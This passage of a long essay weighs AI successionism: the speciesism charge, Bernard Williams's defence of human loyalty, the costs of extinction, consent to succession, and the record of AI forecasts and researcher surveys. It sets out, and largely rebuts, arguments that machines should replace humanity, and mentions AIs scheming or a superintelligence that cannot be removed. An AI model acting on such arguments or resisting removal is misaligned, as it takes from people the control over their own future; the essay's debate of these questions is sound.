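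Resources may not be so scarce either. They are finite, but Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, and machines that don't need air or food could live in places where we can't. If most of them lived elsewhere in the solar system, they would gain hardly anything from having Earth as well.

The change could also harm the people living through it. If Scheffler is right, knowing that humanity was about to end would take much of the meaning out of their lives, even if they were comfortable. Danaher would answer that their lives could keep that meaning as long as they saw the machines as descendants who cared about the same things. So the harm would be small only if most people felt about their successors as Moravec did.

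Since Shiller rules out force, people who rejected extinction could go on having children. If women had one child each on average, the population would halve every generation, and eight billion people would become fewer than a million in 13 generations, or about four centuries. But a separate community of a million people with three children per woman would grow to nearly 200 million in the same time. Voluntary extinction would therefore require almost everyone to agree, and their descendants to keep agreeing for centuries.

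## Whether preferring human beings is a prejudice

Shiller blames much of the resistance to replacement on bias in favour of our own species. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of the same bias in 2015, when the two quarrelled about the dangers of AI. Musk described the quarrel in April 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk called that insane, and Page called him a speciesist. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because of this insult.

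The story suited Musk's case, since he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission to benefit humanity and asking for more than $150 billion in damages. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) gives a milder version, in which Page objected to treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon instead of carbon. Someone could agree with Page's objection and still be horrified by the killing of everyone on Earth. Musk reportedly admitted the charge without answering it, saying "Well, yes, I am pro-human" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, 2024).

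### The charge

Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism", and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. *Science and Speciesism* gives Singer's definition of it as a bias "in favour of the interests of members of one's own species" and against the interests of other species. Singer, who was writing about animals, thought that if a pig feels pain as strongly as a person does, ignoring it because the pig isn't human is like ignoring someone's pain because of their race.

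Applied to artificial successors, the charge becomes an argument like this:

1. Only a being's own qualities, such as the ability to suffer, reason or act morally, can give it a claim on us.
2. Belonging to the human species isn't one of these qualities.
3. Artificial successors could have all of these qualities, and more of them than we do.
4. So it is arbitrary to favour people over such successors merely because they are people.
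5. Beings with more of these qualities matter more, so we should make way for them.

The last step doesn't follow from the others, and Singer's principle counts against it. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes him as saying that the claim to equality "does not depend on intelligence, moral capacity, physical strength". So a genius's toothache matters no more than anyone else's, and a superintelligence's pain would matter more only if it hurt more.

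The last step requires moral status to rise with ability. The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu leans towards this view and accepts what it implies about people. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes him as saying that on such a view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". Most of us would take that as a reason to reject the view. The alternative is a threshold above which everyone has the same full moral status. Machines could then be our equals in moral status but never our superiors, and neither would have to make way for the other. Successionists can still argue, as Shiller does, that the machines' lives would be happier, but that argument is about how to compare populations and doesn't depend on whether anyone is biased towards humans.

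The opening premise is also doubtful. A newborn baby and a person with advanced dementia reason less well than many animals do, but most people think both have a full claim on us. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a burning building. If we hear that a human being is trapped inside, we send help without asking how clever they are. According to the notes, we wouldn't do as much for someone in a permanent vegetative state, so qualities evidently matter too. The philosopher Cora Diamond, whom Grau cites, points out that we don't eat our dead, although a corpse can't suffer, reason or do anything else on the list.

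### Bernard Williams and the universe

The best-known defence of favouring humans is "The Human Prejudice", a lecture by the philosopher Bernard Williams. According to the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* page, Williams says that criticism of this preference involves "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

According to Grau, Williams thought that nothing is important to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. People who favour humans need only claim that humans matter more to *us*, not that they matter in some absolute sense. Williams asked critics of this preference why reason and self-awareness should count for more than the amazing things that insects can do. If they answer that we value reason, the same is true of being human. He suspected that critics who answer that a world with reason in it is simply better are imagining that our best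 qualities are "being cheered on by the universe".

This is a strong reply to some successionists. Sutton asks people to take the universe's point of view, and Faggella told his New York symposium, according to Vox, that "we could ask the cosmic questions". If Williams is right, there is no cosmic point of view from which to judge who should inherit the universe. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, similarly argues that value is always value *to* someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

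But conscious successors would be someone too, and their lives would be valuable to them. Samuel's point defeats the idea that machines would be better for the cosmos, but it gives no reason to ignore a machine that is already here and suffering. Being valuable to ourselves doesn't settle much either, since French aristocrats could have said in 1789 that the aristocracy was valuable to them.

Williams's argument has a similar gap. The teaching notes point out that people who think humans are not more important are also judging from a human point of view. Campaigners against factory farming, for example, object that suffering is bad for whoever suffers, and people can see that without taking up a viewpoint outside the human one. We may have only human values to judge by, but those values include fairness, and a preference for our own species could still turn out to be unfair.

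Williams also attacked the idea of an impartial observer, an imaginary figure who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Some philosophers use this figure as a model for moral judgement. Williams said that anyone who really took in all that suffering would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu replied that the observer would take in all the happiness too. Grau doubts that this would console a sane person much. Perhaps not, but a nurse in an emergency department can decide which of two patients is in more pain without feeling either pain, and impartiality seems to require only that kind of comparison.

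### Is it like racism?

Williams thought that favouring humans works differently from racism. Racists have usually offered false reasons, such as the supposed stupidity of the people they despise, whereas "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason by itself, with no false theory behind it. Savulescu answered that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no theory. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is innocent. If Grau is right, the difference doesn't help the defence much, because a racist who gave no reasons would be no better than one who gave bad ones.

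Williams also noticed that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, whereas animals never will. A conscious machine, however, could demand its rights more eloquently than most of us could. It would be hard to know when to believe it, as with any machine's reports about its feelings.

Preferring human beings can be compared more kindly to loyalty to family. If two children are drowning and one is yours, few people would call you prejudiced for saving yours first. This loyalty has limits, because you can't take a kidney from someone else's child to save your own. It also rests on a relationship, and none of us has a relationship with eight billion people, so loyalty to humanity is perhaps more like patriotism. Some AI researchers distrust even loyalty to family. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in remarks that Slashdot reposts, says he has heard at AI conferences that having children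 makes people too committed to the human species. But the argument could just as easily be reversed to say that people without children are not committed enough.

The case for loyalty to humanity depends on whether loyalty means giving human well-being extra weight or being permitted to put humans first. In the made-up figures for Shiller's argument, the machines' world had 15 times as much well-being as ours, so extra weight would favour our world only if we counted a person's well-being more than 15 times as heavily as a machine's. Few people would defend a bias that large. But parents' loyalty to their children doesn't depend on such a calculation. They are entitled to keep looking after them, however many strangers the money could help instead. If loyalty to humanity is like that, people are entitled to continue to have a future of their own without claiming that it is the best possible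 use of the planet.

We also have to decide who counts as one of us. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon. He thinks we would hardly mind, and concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau agrees that the biology wouldn't matter, but says our everyday idea of humanity was never about biology and would include both halves. This answers Page's complaint about silicon and carbon, because Musk could be loyal to humanity in this everyday sense without caring what anyone is made of. But it also means that machines that had lived among us for long enough might become part of humanity, and then loyalty to humanity would be a reason to look after them.

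### Superior visitors

Williams tested loyalty to the species with a story about aliens who are cleverer and morally better than we are. They conclude that the world would improve if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or perhaps removed us. He suspected that people who care only about a being's qualities would have to collaborate with the aliens. Everyone else could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a small nation resists a larger one that wants to absorb it.

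Singer accepted the challenge and said that the courageous answer is "I'm on the side that does what is right", even if that side is the aliens'. He also thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find no alternative to removing us. Savulescu answered that we could fight out of self-interest even if morality favoured the aliens. As Grau objects, Savulescu thereby gives up on finding a *moral* reason to resist.

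Singer's answer is consistent, but he assumes that the aliens are right. Real people in this position would have only the aliens' word for it. Many colonisers have been sure that they were improving the people they conquered, so we would have good reason to resist even without any special loyalty to our species.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a blunter version in Astral Codex Ten, in which an alien fleet is coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would want humanity to win. He also asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out, and says that would be a very strange use of the word. He argues that everyone has basic rights to life, liberty and property, regardless of who is more advanced.

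This seems the best answer to the charge of speciesism, because it applies to all species equally. Peaceful aliens could use it against an invading human fleet. It also covers most of Williams's story, since altering people's minds without their permission violates their liberty, even if it doesn't hurt. Loyalty to the species is needed as a separate reason only where nobody's rights are at stake, for instance if people chose to have fewer and fewer children while machines took over what they left behind.

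### What extinction would cost

People can also object to the end of humanity because of what would be lost. In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres distinguished the harm of *going* extinct from the harm of *being* extinct. Going extinct could mean more than eight billion early deaths and a special kind of despair, since nobody could take comfort in the thought that the world would go on. Some philosophers think the harms of going extinct are the only ones. On this view, which Torres accepts with some qualifications, extinction would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children.

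Others also count what would be lost in the future. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and 100-year lifespans, about 500 trillion more people would be born. They might finish the scientific projects we have started, and they would have their own songs, jokes and friendships.

Good successors could make up for some of the losses from human extinction. They could be happy in our place and finish our science, though they couldn't give anything back to people who had been killed. Their friendships and jokes might replace ours if we wanted such things to exist in the universe, but not if we wanted our own way of life to continue. Only this last wish involves a preference for humans, so someone can strongly object to extinction without being a speciesist.

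Torres also points out that people who agree on preventing "human extinction" may mean different things by it. Some philosophers use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they are machines. By that definition, our machine descendants could kill every person alive without humanity going extinct.

Murilo Vilaça, who with Lavazza proposed robots as humanity's heirs, criticizes Torres in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026). He complains that Torres dismisses other philosophers' work without reviewing it properly and judges transhumanists by two texts from a single author. He also objects that Torres linked his proposal to "digital eugenics", a term Torres has used for people who want to do away with biology altogether. Vilaça is right about this, since he and Lavazza were asking what to do if humanity was going to go extinct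 anyway.

Vilaça also complains that Torres relies on imagining an all-powerful superintelligence, when we should divide our worry among possible disasters according to the evidence. That is sensible advice about what to prepare for, but we can ask how bad a disaster would be without first showing that it is likely. Vilaça doesn't say that Torres has overstated how bad this one would be. He objects that the conclusion, that killing everyone would be extremely bad, isn't new.

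### Which successors would be acceptable?

Alexander could imagine siding with either Page or Musk in their quarrel. In his hopeful story, people and AIs live together peacefully until the AIs leave to settle the galaxy, where they remember us fondly and make art we couldn't understand. In the gloomy one, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He would be more willing to accept successors that were conscious, lived as separate individuals, cared about art, science and philosophy, and didn't replace us by force.

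None of these conditions mentions species, so Page could hardly object to them, but Williams might ask where they came from. A single vast mind that was blissfully happy, harmed nobody and had no interest in music would fail two of Alexander's tests, yet it is hard to say what would be wrong with it except that it isn't much like us. Consciousness and peacefulness are easier to defend, because they determine whether anyone benefits from the succession and whether anyone gets hurt.

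Alexander doesn't expect the right traits to appear by themselves. A machine with almost any goal would study physics, because physics is useful, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed. If developers or competition shaped machines solely for one purpose, music could disappear.

Another compromise is to let AIs make decisions without giving them the planet. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. Nearly every past society did things that we now find appalling, such as keeping slaves or torturing prisoners, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to get everything right. An AI that kept thinking about ethics might find our mistakes instead of preserving them, as it would if it copied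 today's values.

Under the proposal, the handover should happen only if people have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming, that their preferences are stable, and that they will still change their minds for good reasons. The AIs should also be far more intelligent than people, better at philosophy, and already successful at smaller jobs, such as running a company. People might keep the solar system and let the AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

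Skill at philosophy is the hardest condition to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans. But the purpose of the handover is to get moral conclusions that people haven't reached, and we would need some way to tell whether such a conclusion was a discovery or a mistake. Ethics has no equivalent of Lean, software that can check a mathematical proof even if no mathematician could have found it.

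Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to electing representatives, who also make decisions for us. But voters can remove representatives, whereas people might not be able to remove a superintelligence that had run everything for 50 years, even if it had promised to leave when asked.

One proposal is to give conscious AIs the vote, after which they would gradually come to outnumber us. This sounds fair, and Singer's principle of equal consideration seems to support it. But equal consideration for machines can't simply mean one vote per copy, because a program can copy itself in minutes, and whoever had the most computers could then win any election.

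### Who gets to decide?

Even if the successionists are right that machines would be better than us, it wouldn't follow that they may replace us without our consent. A surgeon who is right that you need an operation still has to ask you first.

The people who want succession seem to know they are in the minority. When a former congressman told Faggella's symposium that AI should remain a tool, Faggella replied that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", according to Vox. Samuel thinks the average person would find the group's answers repugnant. Someone on each side has the same impression, which is some evidence even without a survey. Lanier also thinks few people hold such beliefs, but says that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence". If 5,000 people could bring about succession on their own, each would be deciding for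 more than a million others.

In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio says that people like Page and Sutton want to play "dice with humanity's future". He thinks it should be a crime to try to build AI systems that could overpower us and are designed to have self-interest. Sutton and Shiller both say that succession should be voluntary, so they may agree with Bengio about force. But a company's approval doesn't make succession voluntary for everyone else. A laboratory that takes a 5 per cent risk of losing control of a superintelligence is risking the lives of people who have never heard of the laboratory.

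A successionist could answer that majorities are often wrong. Abolitionists were once a small minority, and they didn't owe slaveholders a veto. This is a good reply if conscious machines already exist and people are mistreating them, because the machines would then have claims that no vote could cancel. But the comparison fails before anyone has built such machines, because abolitionists were helping people who were already suffering, and there is not yet anyone to free. Everyone should therefore be asked before the machines exist, since afterwards there may be no fair way to refuse.

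Bentham's Bulldog thinks the stakes could outweigh people's right to take part in decisions. If there are one day billions of digital minds for every human, and AIs would look after them better than we would, then billions of beings might benefit for each person who loses a say. But anyone can make this argument by imagining a large enough future. A government could use it to justify cancelling elections. The larger the imagined benefit, the less evidence its supporters need that it will happen, which is a good reason to get other people's agreement before acting.

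Majority support for replacing humanity wouldn't settle everything either. People can vote on who governs them, so a majority could perhaps agree to let machines do it, as long as later voters could reverse the decision. But no majority can consent to your death on your behalf, or decide that you may not have children. An extinction that respected everyone's rights would need each person to agree to it.

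Succession might also happen without anyone asking people's permission, because no single decision would bring it about. A patient accepts an AI doctor, a company replaces its accountants, and a ministry lets software draft its laws. None of them has agreed to hand over the world to machines. A law requiring a public vote before machines took over a court or an army would at least give people a specific proposal they could reject.

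## How past predictions fared, and who holds each view

People voting on such a proposal would want to know whose forecasts to believe. Since the 1950s, researchers and businesspeople have predicted dates for advances in AI, and many of those dates have passed.

### Predictions that came too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Both took about 40 years. A program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do", but they still aren't.

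*Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. In July 2020, Elon Musk told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. Five years later, the best AI agent failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

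Herbert Simon correctly predicted that computers would master chess, but it happened 30 years later than he expected. The error makes him a poor guide to dates, but it doesn't support those who thought computers would never play so well.

More recent optimists have a mixed record. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's scorecard of loud public predictions, lists four of its five settled forecasts as misses. The sample is tiny, and selecting loud predictions favours rash ones. One miss is a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. By October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, so Amodei may just have been early. Another is the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. Machines did become good at reading scans, and Hinton's mistake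 was mainly to expect them to replace radiologists, whom hospitals still need because they do much else besides.

### Predictions that came too late

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", who have the best records at predicting world events. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts an 8.6 per cent chance, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025.

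Things with a 2.3 per cent chance do sometimes happen, so this miss alone wouldn't prove much. But the superforecasters also gave low probabilities, of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent, to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three other benchmarks. If the four results had been independent, these figures would put the chance of all four at about 3 in 100,000. They weren't independent, because a general speed-up in AI would raise every score. So the four misses probably came from one large mistake. The experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

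The forecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more in 2024 than they did, so they were not cautious about all technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

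Todd forecast faster progress than most, but he still expected models to score only 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on the FrontierMath problems with known answers. They reached 94 per cent by September. He says part of his mistake was to think in percentage points. If a model's score doubles from 5 to 10 per cent in a year and keeps doubling, it will reach 40 per cent after two more years, whereas someone who adds five points a year will expect 20.

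The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Those are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward, and the Riemann hypothesis is one of them. Few of the researchers can have expected the proof that Alpöge and Claude produced to come so soon, even with Alpöge's guidance.

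The same forecasters did much better on the economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. A forecaster could therefore have been badly wrong about what machines would be able to do but roughly right about their economic effect, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view would lead us to expect, at least over 18 months.

### Why this says little about "never"

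People who say machines will never surpass us are not necessarily making the superforecasters' mistake on a larger scale, because the forecasting record comes mostly from the kinds of task at which machines improve fastest. Forecasters choose questions that will have a clear answer within a few years, which for AI usually means questions about benchmarks. Few people write forecasting questions about whether a machine could bring up a child well or lead a ministry through a scandal, because nobody could agree on how to judge the answers.

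Forecasters can also have a good record on dates and be wrong about the long run. Someone who predicted every New Year from 1958 that no computer would beat the world chess champion in a match that year would have been right 39 times in a row. Those successes would have looked like strong support for the belief that it would never happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the people who did best on short-term questions held any particular view of the long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Such a rule can help predict next year's score, but it can't predict where the trend will stop.

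The record counts against sceptics who said "never" because they expected machines to fail soon, as Dreyfus did with chess and translation. It also gives us less reason to defer to experts who say something is decades away. It doesn't affect arguments like Penrose's, which set no date.

### What AI researchers believe

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel's report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who answered its survey, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics often quote this figure, but it concerns only present methods, as do LeCun's doubts. In another survey of researchers, which Tech Brew (2025) reported the following month, 51 per cent agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24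 per cent disagreed. Many researchers therefore seem to believe that AGI is coming but that bigger versions of today's systems won't be enough.

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. How well this figure represents the whole field depends on how many of the people invited replied and what exactly the survey asked.

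An older survey shows how much these details matter. In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. If half the respondents to such a survey hold a view, the share of all those invited who hold it could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 per cent. The true share is unlikely to be near either end, but people who reply may well differ from those who don't.

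Surveys of AI researchers could be skewed in either direction, depending on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Others stay away because they dislike the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Half of that survey's respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 per cent or more. If many people refused for the same reason as Dietterich, worried researchers would be overrepresented. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings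 have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are.

The wording made an even bigger difference to the dates. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2047. It asked others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first, but the median was 69 years later. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Researchers' opinions about dates are evidently not very stable, so quoting them does little to support either sceptics or believers.

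A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats were not the main answer, as the team explains in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because researchers can think a disaster is possible and still worry more about other things.

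The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened about a year later. The experts had disagreed widely, with a quarter of them putting the chance at 30 per cent or lower and another quarter at 81 per cent or higher. Most of the panel's forecasts were also far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence, but in Todd's comparison the leaders had the smaller error.

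Experts' estimates of the danger from AI depend heavily on how fast they expect it to improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of a deadly AI catastrophe about five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Two people with the same values and the same picture of the danger could therefore reach very different conclusions just because they disagree about the speed of progress.

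### Where the two sides part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests have included many leading AI researchers and critics. They first released the study in December 2025 and revised it the following September. Two language models separately picked out each guest's conclusions about the risks of AI and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. The models also filled in unstated premises that the guests' arguments needed.

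Each premise was a definition, a claim about present facts, a forecast, a causal claim, or a value judgement. The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. For existential risk, this produced 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these as contradictory and looked for the premises on which the two speakers disagreed irreconcilably. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

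| Kind of premise | Example | Share of root disagreements about existential risk | Share about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Good AI systems will be able to contain bad ones | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present or past fact | New technologies have always led to countermeasures | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Value | The upheaval will be worth it | 11.1% | 6.7% |

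The few remaining disagreements were about definitions. Nearly 39 per cent of the premises in the debate about existential risk were about facts, but only 19 per cent of the root disagreements were.

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they broadly agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with time to correct mistakes, and thinks people's own AI assistants will block manipulative ones much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. He adds that there is no second chance after extinction. They would probably agree more if they settled whether an early failure would be small enough to recover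 from.

This is useful evidence, but it comes from guests whom one podcaster chose. The 7,526 contradictory pairs also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, which the models used repeatedly, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated pairs would. The models seem to have extracted the arguments accurately. Two people checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196. Opposing experts in an earlier months-long project also differed mainly about causes and forecasts, and they reached little agreement.

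The result applies to whether machines can surpass us and whether they would then replace us, because those questions are about causes and forecasts. It does not apply to whether replacement would be good, since Shiller could accept every forecast Torres makes and still disagree about whether humanity should continue. The podcast debate about AI companions is a better guide to that question. Value judgements made up a third of the disagreements in that debate, because the speakers differed over what counts as a real relationship as well as over what the companions do to people. But this part of the sample was small, and the higher share of value judgements could be due to chance.

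### What each side says about the other's motives

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing listed nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. One, which he called "heads in the sand", came from people who found the prospect so dreadful that they hoped and believed such machines were impossible. Turing suspected this feeling was especially strong among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought they needed consolation more than refutation. He didn't use this explanation to avoid the other objections, and he answered Lovelace's and the one from Gödel's theorem separately.

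Jan Kulveit, who also led the work on gradual disempowerment, offers a similar explanation of the other side in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Kulveit starts with someone who builds AI and knows the arguments that it may be disastrous. Most people want to think of themselves as good, find it sad that machines may make them obsolete, and don't want to be on the losing side of history. An idea that removes all this discomfort will spread easily, whether or not it is true. Successionism does so by making the builder a hero who helps bring a better form of life into the world.

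This is plausible as psychology, but it fits some successionists better than others. Moravec, Minsky and Sutton all worked on AI, but Shiller is a philosopher and had no such guilt to relieve. The same discomfort could lead a builder to decide that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, and Kulveit says these beliefs are more common. So the theory better explains why builders want a comforting belief than why a few of them choose successionism.

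One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit agreed that the second point had some merit and said he had notes for such an essay. It might point out that believing the world is in danger, and that you are among the few who have noticed, can also make you feel important.

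Critics of the companies suspect that the motive is money. A firm that says its next product may be dangerously intelligent is also telling investors that the product will be powerful. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to get regulations that would burden competitors who give their models away. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company is selling an alternative to language models, and a scholar who has written a book called *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* has a reputation to protect.

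### When a motive matters

None of these motives refutes an argument. If Shiller's premises are true and his conclusion follows from them, it doesn't matter why anyone finds the conclusion attractive. A landlord who argues against rent control may be arguing from self-interest, but we can still check the reasoning and the figures.

Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something. We should ask how much more likely the person would be to say it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a company's unreleased model does better research than its own staff. If the company would announce this 95 per cent of the time when it was true and 80 per cent of the time when it was false, the announcement should raise your estimate only from 50 to 54 per cent. Suppose instead that an employee would resign and issue a public warning 10 per cent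 of the time if it were true and 1 per cent if it were false. Her resignation and warning should raise your estimate from 50 to 91 per cent.

*AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit with a warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence of sincerity, so the warning is hard to dismiss as marketing, but it is weaker evidence that the warning is correct. A company with thousands of employees will probably have a few who are alarmed enough to leave whether or not the danger is real, and newspapers don't report on the ones who stay because they are not worried.

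In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The number of signatures suggests that the worry isn't limited to outsiders and eccentrics. But signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning would have been. The employees asked for tools that could slow every company at once, which wouldn't put their own employers at a disadvantage. Senior figures signed too, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Investors would also be pleased to hear the signatories' statement that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.

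Company leaders had strong reasons to exaggerate what AI would soon be able to do, yet in Todd's comparison their forecasts were more accurate than those of people with nothing to sell. That is a reason to take their next forecast about capabilities seriously, but not to trust them equally about jobs or safety, where they have less of a record. Claims that outsiders can check are better still, because they don't require trust. Anyone with enough computing power can check Anthropic's claim about the Riemann hypothesis by running the proof through Lean. Outsiders can't do the same for claims about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because METR's assessment contains redactions.
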